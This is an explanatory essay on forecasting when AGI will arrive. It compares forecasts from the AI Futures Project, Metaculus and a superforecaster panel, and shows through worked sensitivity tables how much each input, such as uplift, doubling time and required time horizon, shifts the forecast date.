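# Which beliefs short AGI timelines depend on

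## Short timelines and the four beliefs behind them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, unlike earlier systems that could do only one kind of task, such as playing chess or translating text. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some step on the way to it, will arrive. Forecasters spread their probability over many years and usually quote the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. A timeline is short if its median falls by the end of 2036.

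Short timelines used to be rare. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how expert forecasts moved over five years from the middle of the century towards the near term. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power now have central estimates in the 2030s, and some heads of AI laboratories predict AGI within one to four years.

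People who defend short AGI timelines tend to rely on four beliefs: that general methods plus computing power outperform hand-designed methods, that a system which predicts well has understood something, that present trends will continue, and that benchmarks (standard tests on which developers compare models) measure real ability. Each belief has a weak form and a strong form. A forecast that needs only the weak form can still be right if the strong form is false, so it matters which form a forecaster is using.

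### Naming the milestone

Forecasters define AGI differently. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, equates AGI with a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An AI that did most office work about as well as an ordinary employee would meet the first definition but fall well short of the second.

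Many forecasts date something narrower than AGI. The AI Futures Project's main milestone has been the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading developer would rather keep than its whole human coding staff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. Other people use "timelines" to mean the time until the first large effects on the physical world, or until human decisions no longer change the outcome. The blogger thezvi lists half a dozen such events in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

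A date without a milestone is therefore close to meaningless, and nobody can mark it right or wrong afterwards. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean essay on how to score forecasts, gives a recent example. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and doesn't define the term, although Benaich grades his own predictions every year. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drew a similar complaint when it predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives the company some credit for predicting anything at all, but says a more precise prediction would have been better and then has to work out what would prove this one false.

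The same people can give dates decades apart depending on which milestone they are asked about. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

### Four measures

Forecasters need a quantity they can project forward, and four come up again and again.

Effective compute is training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into making a model) multiplied by the efficiency gains of better software. If a developer uses four times as much calculation on its new model as on the last one, and its improved methods need only a third of the calculation to get the same result, the new model has twelve times the effective compute. This measure is awkward because somebody has to choose a test of capability before anyone can say that two models get the same result. The AI Futures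 Project concedes this, and in August 2026 it called the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. In August the AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 points, rising by about 15 points a year, and Chinese developers about seven months behind, or roughly nine points at that rate. The project's forecasting model assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points, so the index and effective compute track the same trend.

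A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known series, mostly from software tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of around five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about twelve. She doesn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, because the test suite has few very long tasks and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder and harder to measure.

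Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a group of workers, so an uplift of 2x means they do the same work in half the time. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses uplift to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed that AI was making programmers at the leading companies 2x as fast, that the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, and counting from August 2026 gives May 2028.

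Anyone can redo that calculation with other inputs, and the inputs are uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average of 4x, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors think is probably an overestimate. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement between the two.

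### The four beliefs, weak and strong

| Belief | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| The bitter lesson | General methods that use more computing power win in the long run | No new ideas are needed |
| Prediction as understanding | Predicting text teaches a model something about the world | Predicting text is enough for general intelligence |
| Trend continuation | Growth lasts a few more years | Growth lasts until AGI |
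| Benchmark validity | Scores track ability roughly | Scores equal ability at real work |

The bitter lesson takes its name from a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that in fields such as chess, Go and speech recognition, general methods of search and learning that could use more computing power eventually beat programs with human knowledge built in. The weak version of the lesson is a claim about the long run with no date attached, and unlike the strong version, it isn't tied to today's methods. Someone could accept it and still expect AGI in 2070 because they think nobody has yet invented the general method that will win.

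The strong version of "no new ideas" is harder to pin down than it looks. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, attributes recent progress to four drivers: pretraining (learning to predict a vast amount of text), reinforcement learning (practice on tasks, with a reward for success), test-time compute (more calculation while the model works on an answer) and agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools over many steps). Each of them can use more computing power, as Sutton would expect. But someone who expected in 2020 that scaling up pretraining would be enough would have been wrong, and whether the other three count as new ideas is partly a matter of taste.

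Prediction as understanding is a belief about pretraining alone. A model trained to predict the next move in written records of chess games will do better if it internally tracks where the pieces are, so training pushes it to represent the board. The weak version of the belief is that text about the rest of the world has the same effect to some degree. The strong version is that enough pretraining produces general intelligence with nothing added.

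At least one well-known short timeline did not depend on the strong version. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls the intuition behind Kokotajlo's median of 2027 when the two began work on their scenario in early 2024. Models already seemed very good at nearly everything except long-horizon agency, meaning work that takes many steps over a long time, and the main remaining task was to train them for that. On this view, models had gained much of their ability from prediction and would need a different kind of training for the rest.

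Of the four beliefs, trend continuation has the two versions that differ least, though the difference depends on the forecast. If someone expects the milestone at the end of 2027, "a few more years" and "until AGI" mean the same period. For someone with a median of 2033, growth has to hold for about seven years, which is long enough to run into limits on money, chips and electricity that a forecaster with a 2027 date can ignore.

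Recent evidence supports the weak version. Todd argued in March 2025 that his four drivers would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. His figures for what a "continuation of trend" would mean by the end of 2026 underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached around twelve hours, and she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. This evidence covers only eighteen months, however, and does not show that growth will last into the 2030s.

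Of the four beliefs, forecasters dispute benchmark validity most directly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports the weak version, that scores rise and fall with ability. It estimates that 50% horizons on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and that this gap does not seem to be growing rapidly. On software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, the horizon looks about 20 times longer than on the suite. These estimates count strongly against the strong version, because one model's horizon varies so much with the kind of work, but they are compatible with the weak version.

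Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, he argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do on real research, and that the gap is widening. His main disagreement with Redwood Research is about whether the gap is stable. If real horizons are always a third of measured ones, a forecaster can apply a fixed discount and push the date back by a set number of months. If the gap is widening, real ability is growing more slowly than the scores, and the trend line is too steep. Naam admits that he has little data from Anthropic.

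### Where the forecasts stand

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are the most detailed of the short ones. In August 2026 its three forecasters gave medians for the Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). These medians are within about two years of each other, but the ranges around them differ much more. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% point was October 2070, so even with a short median he left a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would take at least forty years longer.

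A lopsided range like that also moves the median away from the most likely year. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their most likely year when they published it, and that their medians were somewhat later.

In November the group moved its forecasts earlier, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical pace. All of the authors now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Less than three months before, Kokotajlo's even-odds date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was the end of 2028, and Lifland's was around 2030. The authors assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Thezvi, who also takes the METR estimate seriously, puts the chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher arriving in 2027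 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind the estimate.

The forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* are at the other end. The institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave 2050 for AGI and the median superforecaster 2047. According to Lee's summary, the panel's definition requires AI that beats a top-tenth professional on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost.

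The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that people often leave out when they quote them. The panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Halving it gives, very roughly, the 40% chance of AGI by 2050 that the experts' answers imply, and the median date without the condition would be later.

Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of volunteer forecasters, falls between the two. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), a secondhand account from early in the year, reports a Metaculus forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

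| Forecaster | Milestone | Date of forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 |
| Halstead | Automated Coder | August 2026 | January 2029 |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | August 2026 | January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, all authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | Probably during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | July 2026 | August 2028 |
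| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, panel's definition | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, panel's definition | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |

Every forecast in the table except the panel's two counts as short under the 2036 cutoff. Some of the gap comes from the different milestones, since automating a company's programmers is easier than beating strong professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks. Sarma and colleagues doubt that definitions explain all of the disagreement. They find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Those people must differ in what they believe about how AI progress works, and the four beliefs are the obvious candidates. If a forecaster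 with a median of 2030 is wrong about one of them, does the date move, and if so, by months or by decades?

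## How to test whether a forecast depends on a belief

You can test whether a forecast depends on a belief by removing the belief and redoing the forecast. This is easiest when the forecast comes from a model with named inputs, but the same steps apply to a date someone reached by judgement.

1. Fix the milestone and the baseline, meaning the median before anything changes, the day the forecaster gave it and any conditions on it.
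2. State the belief in one version, weak or strong, and keep to that version.
3. Find the quantity through which the belief affects the date, such as a starting level or a doubling time.
4. Either delete the belief, by becoming uncertain whether it is true, or negate it, by assuming that it is false.
5. Put the new value into the forecast and recompute the median.
6. Class the belief. It is decisive if the median moves past the end of 2036, substantial if the median moves two years or more later but stays within 2036, and minor if it moves by less than two years.
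7. Remove beliefs two at a time, because two minor beliefs can be substantial together.

The thresholds in step 6 are conventions, and the class depends on the forecast as well as the belief. A delay of four and a half years counts as substantial for a forecast of May 2028, but as decisive for a forecast of October 2032, Metaculus's date for the "first general AI system", because it moves that forecast to 2037.

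The baseline needs to be chosen carefully because forecasts may assume different conditions. In August the AI Futures Project decided that its dates would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documents had implied an allowance for government action and other slowdowns, although some of its forecasters made no such allowance. Differences between dates from before and after that decision may therefore be partly due to the change in assumptions.

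People's forecasts also differ from the outputs of the models they run. The timelines model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder. Lifland's median was 2030 because he added time for undiscovered flaws in the model. A test should therefore compare two outputs of the same model or two considered judgements by the same person.

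### A forecast with three inputs

Kokotajlo's uplift calculation is a good forecast to practise on because it has only three inputs: the uplift now (u), the time in which uplift minus 1 doubles (D), and the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives (U). Uplift minus 1 is the growing quantity because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help at all. The formula is:

months = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

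With Kokotajlo's August medians of 2x, 5 months and 20x, the calculation again gives 21 months and a date of May 2028. AI's contribution (uplift minus 1) doubles every 5 months, reaching 2 in January 2027, 4 in June, 8 in November and 16 in April 2028. It then takes a little over a month to reach 19, which corresponds to 20x uplift.

Other values are defensible for each input. For current uplift, Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, the bottom of METR's range, as roughly a lower bound, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. For the doubling time, they start with Anthropic's staff surveys, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The model in the second survey was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives about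 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. For the endpoint, the full AI Futures Model gives 32x, which Lifland and colleagues lower because that model leaves out the possibility that AIs do coding tasks less efficiently than humans.

The table changes the inputs singly and then together.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder | Class |
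|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 21 | May 2028 | Baseline |
| Uplift now 4x | 2.66 | 13 | September 2027 | Minor |
| Uplift now 1.2x | 6.57 | 33 | May 2029 | Minor |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 | November 2027 | Minor |
| Doubling time 10 months | 4.25 | 42 | February 2030 | Minor |
| Endpoint 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 | Minor |
| Each doubling takes 20% longer than the last | 4.25 | 29 | January 2029 | Minor |
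| 1.2x and 32x | 7.28 | 36 | August 2029 | Minor |
| 10 months and 32x | 4.95 | 50 | October 2030 | Substantial |
| 1.2x and 10 months | 6.57 | 66 | February 2032 | Substantial |
| 1.2x, 10 months and 32x | 7.28 | 73 | September 2032 | Substantial |

No single change delays the date by two years. Even an uplift of 1.04x, which removes nearly all of AI's present contribution, gives 44 months and a delay of just under two years.

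The endpoint has so little effect because it enters the formula only as a logarithm. Doubling the endpoint adds one more doubling, which takes five months however high the endpoint already is. If the Automated Coder needed an uplift of 1,000x, fifty times Kokotajlo's figure, the date would move only to October 2030. The doubling time multiplies everything else, so doubling it doubles the whole wait. Making the doubling time 2.35 times as long delays the date as much as making the endpoint 50 times as high.

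Present uplift is also inside the logarithm, but it is harder to dismiss because the formula uses u − 1, which gets very small when uplift is close to 1. Lowering uplift from 2x to 1.2x cuts u − 1 to a fifth, which adds 2.3 doublings, or nearly a year. Lowering it from 1.2x to 1.04x adds the same amount, although a difference of 0.16 between two estimates would hardly matter at 4x.

The combined delay is also longer than the sum of the separate delays. Separately, the changes to 1.2x, 10 months and 32x delay the forecast by about 12, 21 and 4 months, or roughly three years in all. Together they delay it by more than four years, because the slower doubling time also applies to the extra doublings that the other two changes require. Step 7 is there to catch this interaction.

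All of these dates still imply short timelines. With the other inputs unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive after 2036 only if the doubling time averaged more than 29 months, nearly six times Kokotajlo's figure. With uplift at 1.2x and the endpoint at 32x, the threshold falls to 17 months.

The formula can't represent every doubt. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update objected that a speed-up multiplies the work of human programmers, and any multiple of zero programmers is zero. On this view, no speed-up, however large, is evidence that a company could do without human programmers. The objection has some support, because at a 20x speed-up programmers do their old work in a twentieth of the time. They could still be doing 5% of what they did before, and that 5% might be work AI can't do.

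Success also varies a lot by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's autonomous agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The full AI Futures Model deals with the problem by assuming that AI can eventually do every coding task. A forecaster would have to replace the formula to test that assumption, because no value of U represents the possibility that people remain necessary.

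### Finding the right quantity

Some published numbers that resemble the formula's uplift value measure something else. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in November METR found Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Putting 12x into the formula gives an Automated Coder in four months. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff answered with little effort and one person's speed-up differs from a speed-up of the whole company.

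The AI Futures Project's estimate, drawn from the same METR report, that AI has sped up Anthropic's overall progress 1.7x invites the opposite mistake. Entering 1.7x as uplift gives 24 months, which is later than the baseline and so a change in the wrong direction. Lifland and colleagues treated the figure as a reason to expect the Superhuman AI Researcher years sooner. They point out that speeding up all progress by 1.7x is a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7x more productive. Research also needs computing power and time for experiments, so the uplift in labour would usually have to be well above 1.7x to speed up overall progress that much.

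Some beliefs, such as "good prediction amounts to understanding", aren't inputs to the uplift model. Such a belief can affect the date only by changing one of the three numbers or by raising the chance that growth stops. If a forecaster can't say which of these it changes, the forecast probably doesn't depend on the belief.

### Deleting a belief or negating it

Suppose a forecaster believes the doubling time is 5 months. To negate the belief, she might assume 10 months, which moves her forecast from May 2028 to February 2030. To delete it, she has to decide what she would think without it, and she might consider 3.5, 5 and 10 months equally likely. Her median stays at May 2028, but she now gives a one-in-three chance to an earlier date and a one-in-three chance to February 2030.

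Negating a belief shows how much it would matter if the belief were false, while deleting it shows how much the forecast relies on the forecaster's confidence in it. Deletion is harder because it needs a fallback view, and two people may not choose the same one. Negation can be ambiguous because many beliefs can be false in more than one way. If the trend doesn't continue, it could slow a little, stop or speed up.

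It usually saves work to assume the belief is false before trying to delete it. Someone who has deleted a belief gives some weight to its being true and some to its being false, so her median forecast falls between the medians for those two cases. If assuming the belief is false moves the median by only six months, deleting it can't move the median by more, so there is no need to choose a fallback.

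Negating the belief that the trend will continue can change a forecast much more than deleting it. If uplift stopped growing for good at 10x, the Automated Coder would never arrive in Kokotajlo's calculation. Deleting the belief means allowing some chance q of a lasting stall, which moves the median to the date by which the original forecast reached a probability of 0.5 / (1 − q).

Halstead's version of the AI Futures Model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. If that model leaves out permanent stalls, adding a 30% chance of one moves the median to the date when the original forecast reaches 71%, a little after January 2030. A 45% chance moves it to the date when the original forecast reaches 91%, after January 2035. The belief that no permanent stall will happen becomes decisive only when the chance of one is around 50%.

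### Screening off

A parent's height helps to predict how tall a child will be as an adult, but once you have measured the grown child, the parent's height adds nothing. Statisticians say that the measurement screens off the parent's height. Measurements of how fast AI improves can screen off beliefs about why it improves in the same way. In 2019, a forecaster needed a theory, such as the bitter lesson, to predict the progress of language models. A forecaster today can look at the trend in time horizons or uplift, and a theory that predicts growth adds little to an estimate of where the trend will be in a year.

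*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives an example. Greenblatt had found some arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, particularly for programming tasks that are easy to check, because developers were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. If the arguments had been right, the 50% time horizon might have reached eight hours by August. Instead, he saw it double about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jump. He could now estimate the year's pace from these measurements instead of guessing it from the scale of the training.

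A measured pace can still change, as Todd's underestimates for 2026 showed. Theories are most useful for judging whether a trend will last, which matters more the further away the date is. Suppose two forecasters accept the same uplift trend. One has a theory that explains it and sees a 5% chance each year that it breaks down. The other has no theory and puts the chance at 20%. Over the 21 months to May 2028, the first gives the trend a 91% chance of lasting and the second gives it 67%, so both still expect the Automated Coder on schedule. Over the 73 months of the table's last row, the chances fall to 73% and 26%, so the second forecaster's median is no longer in 2032.

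Direct evidence about whether the trend will last is thinner and covers less time. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but said that its understanding had changed several times and that it wasn't confident. Even if METR is right, its assessment doesn't cover about the last half year before May 2028.

Screening off also requires a good measurement, because a forecast based on a poorly measured trend depends more on theory. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the analysis handles the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes models from other companies. Infobae adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have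 been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

A trend in benchmark scores makes theories unnecessary only for forecasting benchmark scores. If Naam is right that progress on real research tasks is slower, a forecaster predicting real work still needs a view of how benchmark scores relate to performance on those tasks.

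### Where the test goes wrong

Critics of short timelines often test only the strong version of a belief. For uplift, the strong version of trend continuation is that every doubling takes five months until the Automated Coder arrives. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer than the one before, the fourth takes nearly nine months, and the Automated Coder arrives in January 2029, eight months late. Refuting the strong version therefore doesn't refute the forecast, which requires only an average doubling time below 29 months for the Automated Coder to arrive by the end of 2036.

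A forecaster can also count the same doubt twice. Someone might raise the doubling time from 5 months to 10 because they think real work is harder than benchmarks, then raise it to 20 because they think the trend is bound to slow. Together, these changes move the forecast date for the Automated Coder to September 2033. If both judgements come from the same evidence that AI does worse on messy tasks, only one adjustment is justified, and the date should be February 2030.

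Halstead thinks the bottleneck for the Automated Coder could be what he calls "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether AI reasons soundly and does what its users want. Problems of this kind have already held uplift down, so the measured trend ought to include their effect, and a separate delay would count it twice. He thinks an extra delay would be right only if technical skill is of little use without these qualities and they improve more slowly than it does, because the trend itself could then slow once they become the limit.

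Inputs that come from the same evidence should be changed together, because testing them one at a time hides their combined effect. If the survey figures are taken at face value, with uplift at 4x and a corrected doubling time of 3.5 months, the Automated Coder is about nine months away. If staff exaggerated in the second survey and the true figure was 2x, changing the starting uplift alone gives 15 months. But the doubling time was calculated from the rise between the two surveys, so it changes too. Measured as uplift above 1x, a rise from 1.25x to 2x is two doublings, while a rise from 1.25x to 4x is nearly 3.6. With the same correction for the unusually strong model, each doubling now takes a little over six months, and the wait is about 27 months. The exaggerated survey figure therefore changes the forecast by about a year and a half, three times as much as the single change suggests.

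If staff had overstated AI's contribution by the same factor in both surveys, the overstatement would not have affected the doubling time. So a forecaster who doubts self-reports has to say whether the exaggeration has been growing.

When Redwood Research revised its own estimates, several inputs changed together for good reason. The author came to think that AI was further along and more useful at a given level of capability, and so expected faster progress this year. A forecaster who accepted the first two changes but kept the old rate of progress would have had a combination of inputs that the author considered unlikely.

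It can also be hard to divide a change in the date among its causes. In April the AI Futures Project shortened Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. On a simple exponential trend, cutting the required horizon to a third saves 1.6 doublings, which is 8.7 months at the old doubling time but 6.3 at the new one. The effect attributed to each change therefore depends on which is applied first, so a report of how much one belief matters should give the values of the other inputs.

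The last common error is to look only at the median. Halstead thought his model was too confident, so he cut its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. His median was still January 2029, but his 90% point moved to January 2050, roughly fifteen years later than the model's. He attributed part of the adjustment to "unknown unknowns", and a classification based on medians alone would miss most of their effect on his forecast.

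Evidence for longer timelines tends to widen the range of possible dates. The AI Futures Project said that another year of data should narrow its uncertainty on average, but that it might become less confident if timelines started to look longer. Computing power and the number of researchers grow more slowly in later years, so each further step takes longer and the range widens. When removing a belief moves the median by 18 months, it is worth checking the 90% point as well, since that may have moved by decades.

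## Which inputs move the date in current forecasting models

Kokotajlo's uplift formula takes the doubling time as given. Fuller models try to derive growth from its causes, such as computing power, staff and research, so they rest on more assumptions that could be wrong. The best known is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025. Its developers say that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, counts 33 parameters in the model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents his own eight-parameter alternative. A handful of the 33 account for most of the variation in the larger model's forecast dates.

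### How the AI Futures Model reaches a date

The model finds the date of the Automated Coder by going round a loop.

1. The forecaster enters two projections, one of the leading developer's compute and one of its human staff. Fixed shares of the compute go to training, to experiments and to running AI coders.
2. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute.
3. A side calculation finds how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It takes METR's series of 80% time horizons, swaps each model's release date for its effective compute, and extends the line until the horizon reaches a length that the forecaster has chosen.
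4. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Two points fix the curve: the forecaster's estimate of present uplift, and 100% at the level from step 3.
5. Coding labour, human and artificial, combines with experiment compute and with "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. The result is research effort.
6. Research effort raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns. Higher efficiency means more effective compute, and the loop goes back to step 2.

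The model uses time horizons only at step 3, so any doubt about their trend, or about the length an Automated Coder would need, affects the forecast through one number, the effective compute at which coding is fully automatic. One of the builders said they wanted to estimate that number in other ways too, such as from the computing power of the human brain, but ran out of time before the launch. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described this reliance on horizons as a feature of the original version. It thought its modelling and evidence had noticeably improved since, and its dates had become slightly earlier.

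Steps 4 to 6 let AI speed up its own development, but the effect is modest for a long time. Coding tasks substitute only weakly for one another in the model, so if AI can do nine tenths of them, progress is still limited by how fast people do the rest. Having a hundred times as many coders working in parallel also speeds up progress only about as much as having the same coders work ten times as fast. With Lifland's median settings, AI was making software research only 1.1 times as fast in December 2025 as it would have been without AI.

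The model's definition of an Automated Coder limits how much compute the AI can use. A developer must be able to replace all its human coders with AI, using no more than 5% of its compute, and still go as fast as it would have with those coders and no AI. If AI could do all the coding in 2031 but needed far more than 5% of the compute, and only came within the limit in 2035, the model's date would be 2035.

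### Shape, slope and finish line

In step 3, the forecaster must decide how fast horizons are doubling now, whether the doublings get easier, and how long a horizon is long enough. The doubling difficulty growth factor, d, covers the second decision. Each doubling takes d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the one before. Growth is exponential when d is 1, faster than exponential when d is below 1, and slower when d is above 1. The model builders' median for d is 0.92, according to *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), which answers a critique of their earlier model.

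Kwa reports that this parameter alone could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He doesn't list the values he used for the other parameters, so the range is hard to compare with any one person's forecast. Kokotajlo ran a cleaner test on his own settings, and users in the discussion after the release tried the sliders on the model's website, starting from the default values.

| Change | Settings | Automated Coder |
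|---|---|---|
| None | Kokotajlo, December 2025 | 2029 |
| Plain exponential growth | Kokotajlo, December 2025 | 2034 |
| Plain exponential growth, doubling time about 4 months | Kokotajlo, December 2025 | 2030 |
| Growth factor 0.99 | Website | January 2040 |
| Growth factor 1 | Website | 2042 |
| Doubling time 9.5 months | Website | December 2039 |
| Longest required horizon on offer, growth factor 0.95 | Website | July 2038 |

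The belief in faster-than-exponential growth moves Kokotajlo's forecast substantially if horizons double at the rate he assumed, but only slightly if they double every four months. With the website's settings, both this belief and the present doubling time are decisive. The required horizon matters much less, since raising it to the maximum did not by itself move the date close to 2040.

Kokotajlo doubted that he should keep everything else fixed when he switched to an exponential trend. He argued that, on the natural reading of a time horizon, you are better off hiring a person for tasks longer than the horizon and using the AI for shorter ones. On an exponential trend, AI never beats people at tasks of every length, so anyone who insists on that trend needs a different reading of the horizon, and probably a different required length as well.

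Forecasters disagree widely about the required time horizon. In December Lifland's median requirement was 125 years and Kokotajlo's was three. One critic of the model thought both were far longer than needed for coding to stop being the bottleneck in research, and Kokotajlo agreed about the 125 years. Another reader defended long requirements as a way of allowing for tacit knowledge, the things an experienced programmer knows about a project but has never written down. It is also unclear whether an AI with a three-year horizon would do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with hardly any.

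A disagreement by a factor of 40 ought to wreck the forecast, and it does much less damage than you would expect. The number of months until horizons reach the required length is roughly

months = D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

where D is the present doubling time in months and n is the number of doublings still needed. (If d is 1, use D × n.) GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Counting 2,000 working hours to the year, it was 12.2 doublings short of a one-year horizon, 13.8 short of three years and 19.1 short of 125 years. If effective compute goes on growing at a steady rate, these are the dates:

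| Required horizon | D = 5.5, d = 1 | D = 5.5, d = 0.92 | D = 4, d = 1 | D = 4, d = 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | March 2031 | April 2029 | September 2029 | April 2028 |
| 3 years | December 2031 | July 2029 | March 2030 | June 2028 |
| 125 years | May 2034 | March 2030 | January 2032 | December 2028 |

Raising the requirement from one year to 125 years delays the forecast date by more than three years in the first column and by eight months in the last. When doublings get easier, the last ones happen so quickly that the exact requirement hardly affects the date. A forecaster who assumes d = 1 therefore needs a much more precise estimate of what an Automated Coder requires than one who assumes d = 0.92.

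The formula is cruder than the model. It gives December 2031 for a plain exponential with Kokotajlo's three years, while the model gave 2034. Much of the gap probably arises because the formula ignores the slower growth in compute and staff that the model's builders expect in later years. A delay from any other cause also pushes the remaining doublings into those slower years, which makes the delay longer.

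Estimates of the present doubling time have changed. The horizon of the best models went from 15 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 26 minutes with GPT-5, which implies about seven months per doubling. In December, Lifland's median estimate was 5.5 months. Kokotajlo thought then that progress had been faster since 2024 because companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which they could not continue at the same pace once it took up most of their training compute. He thought progress would more likely than not slow in the next year or two.

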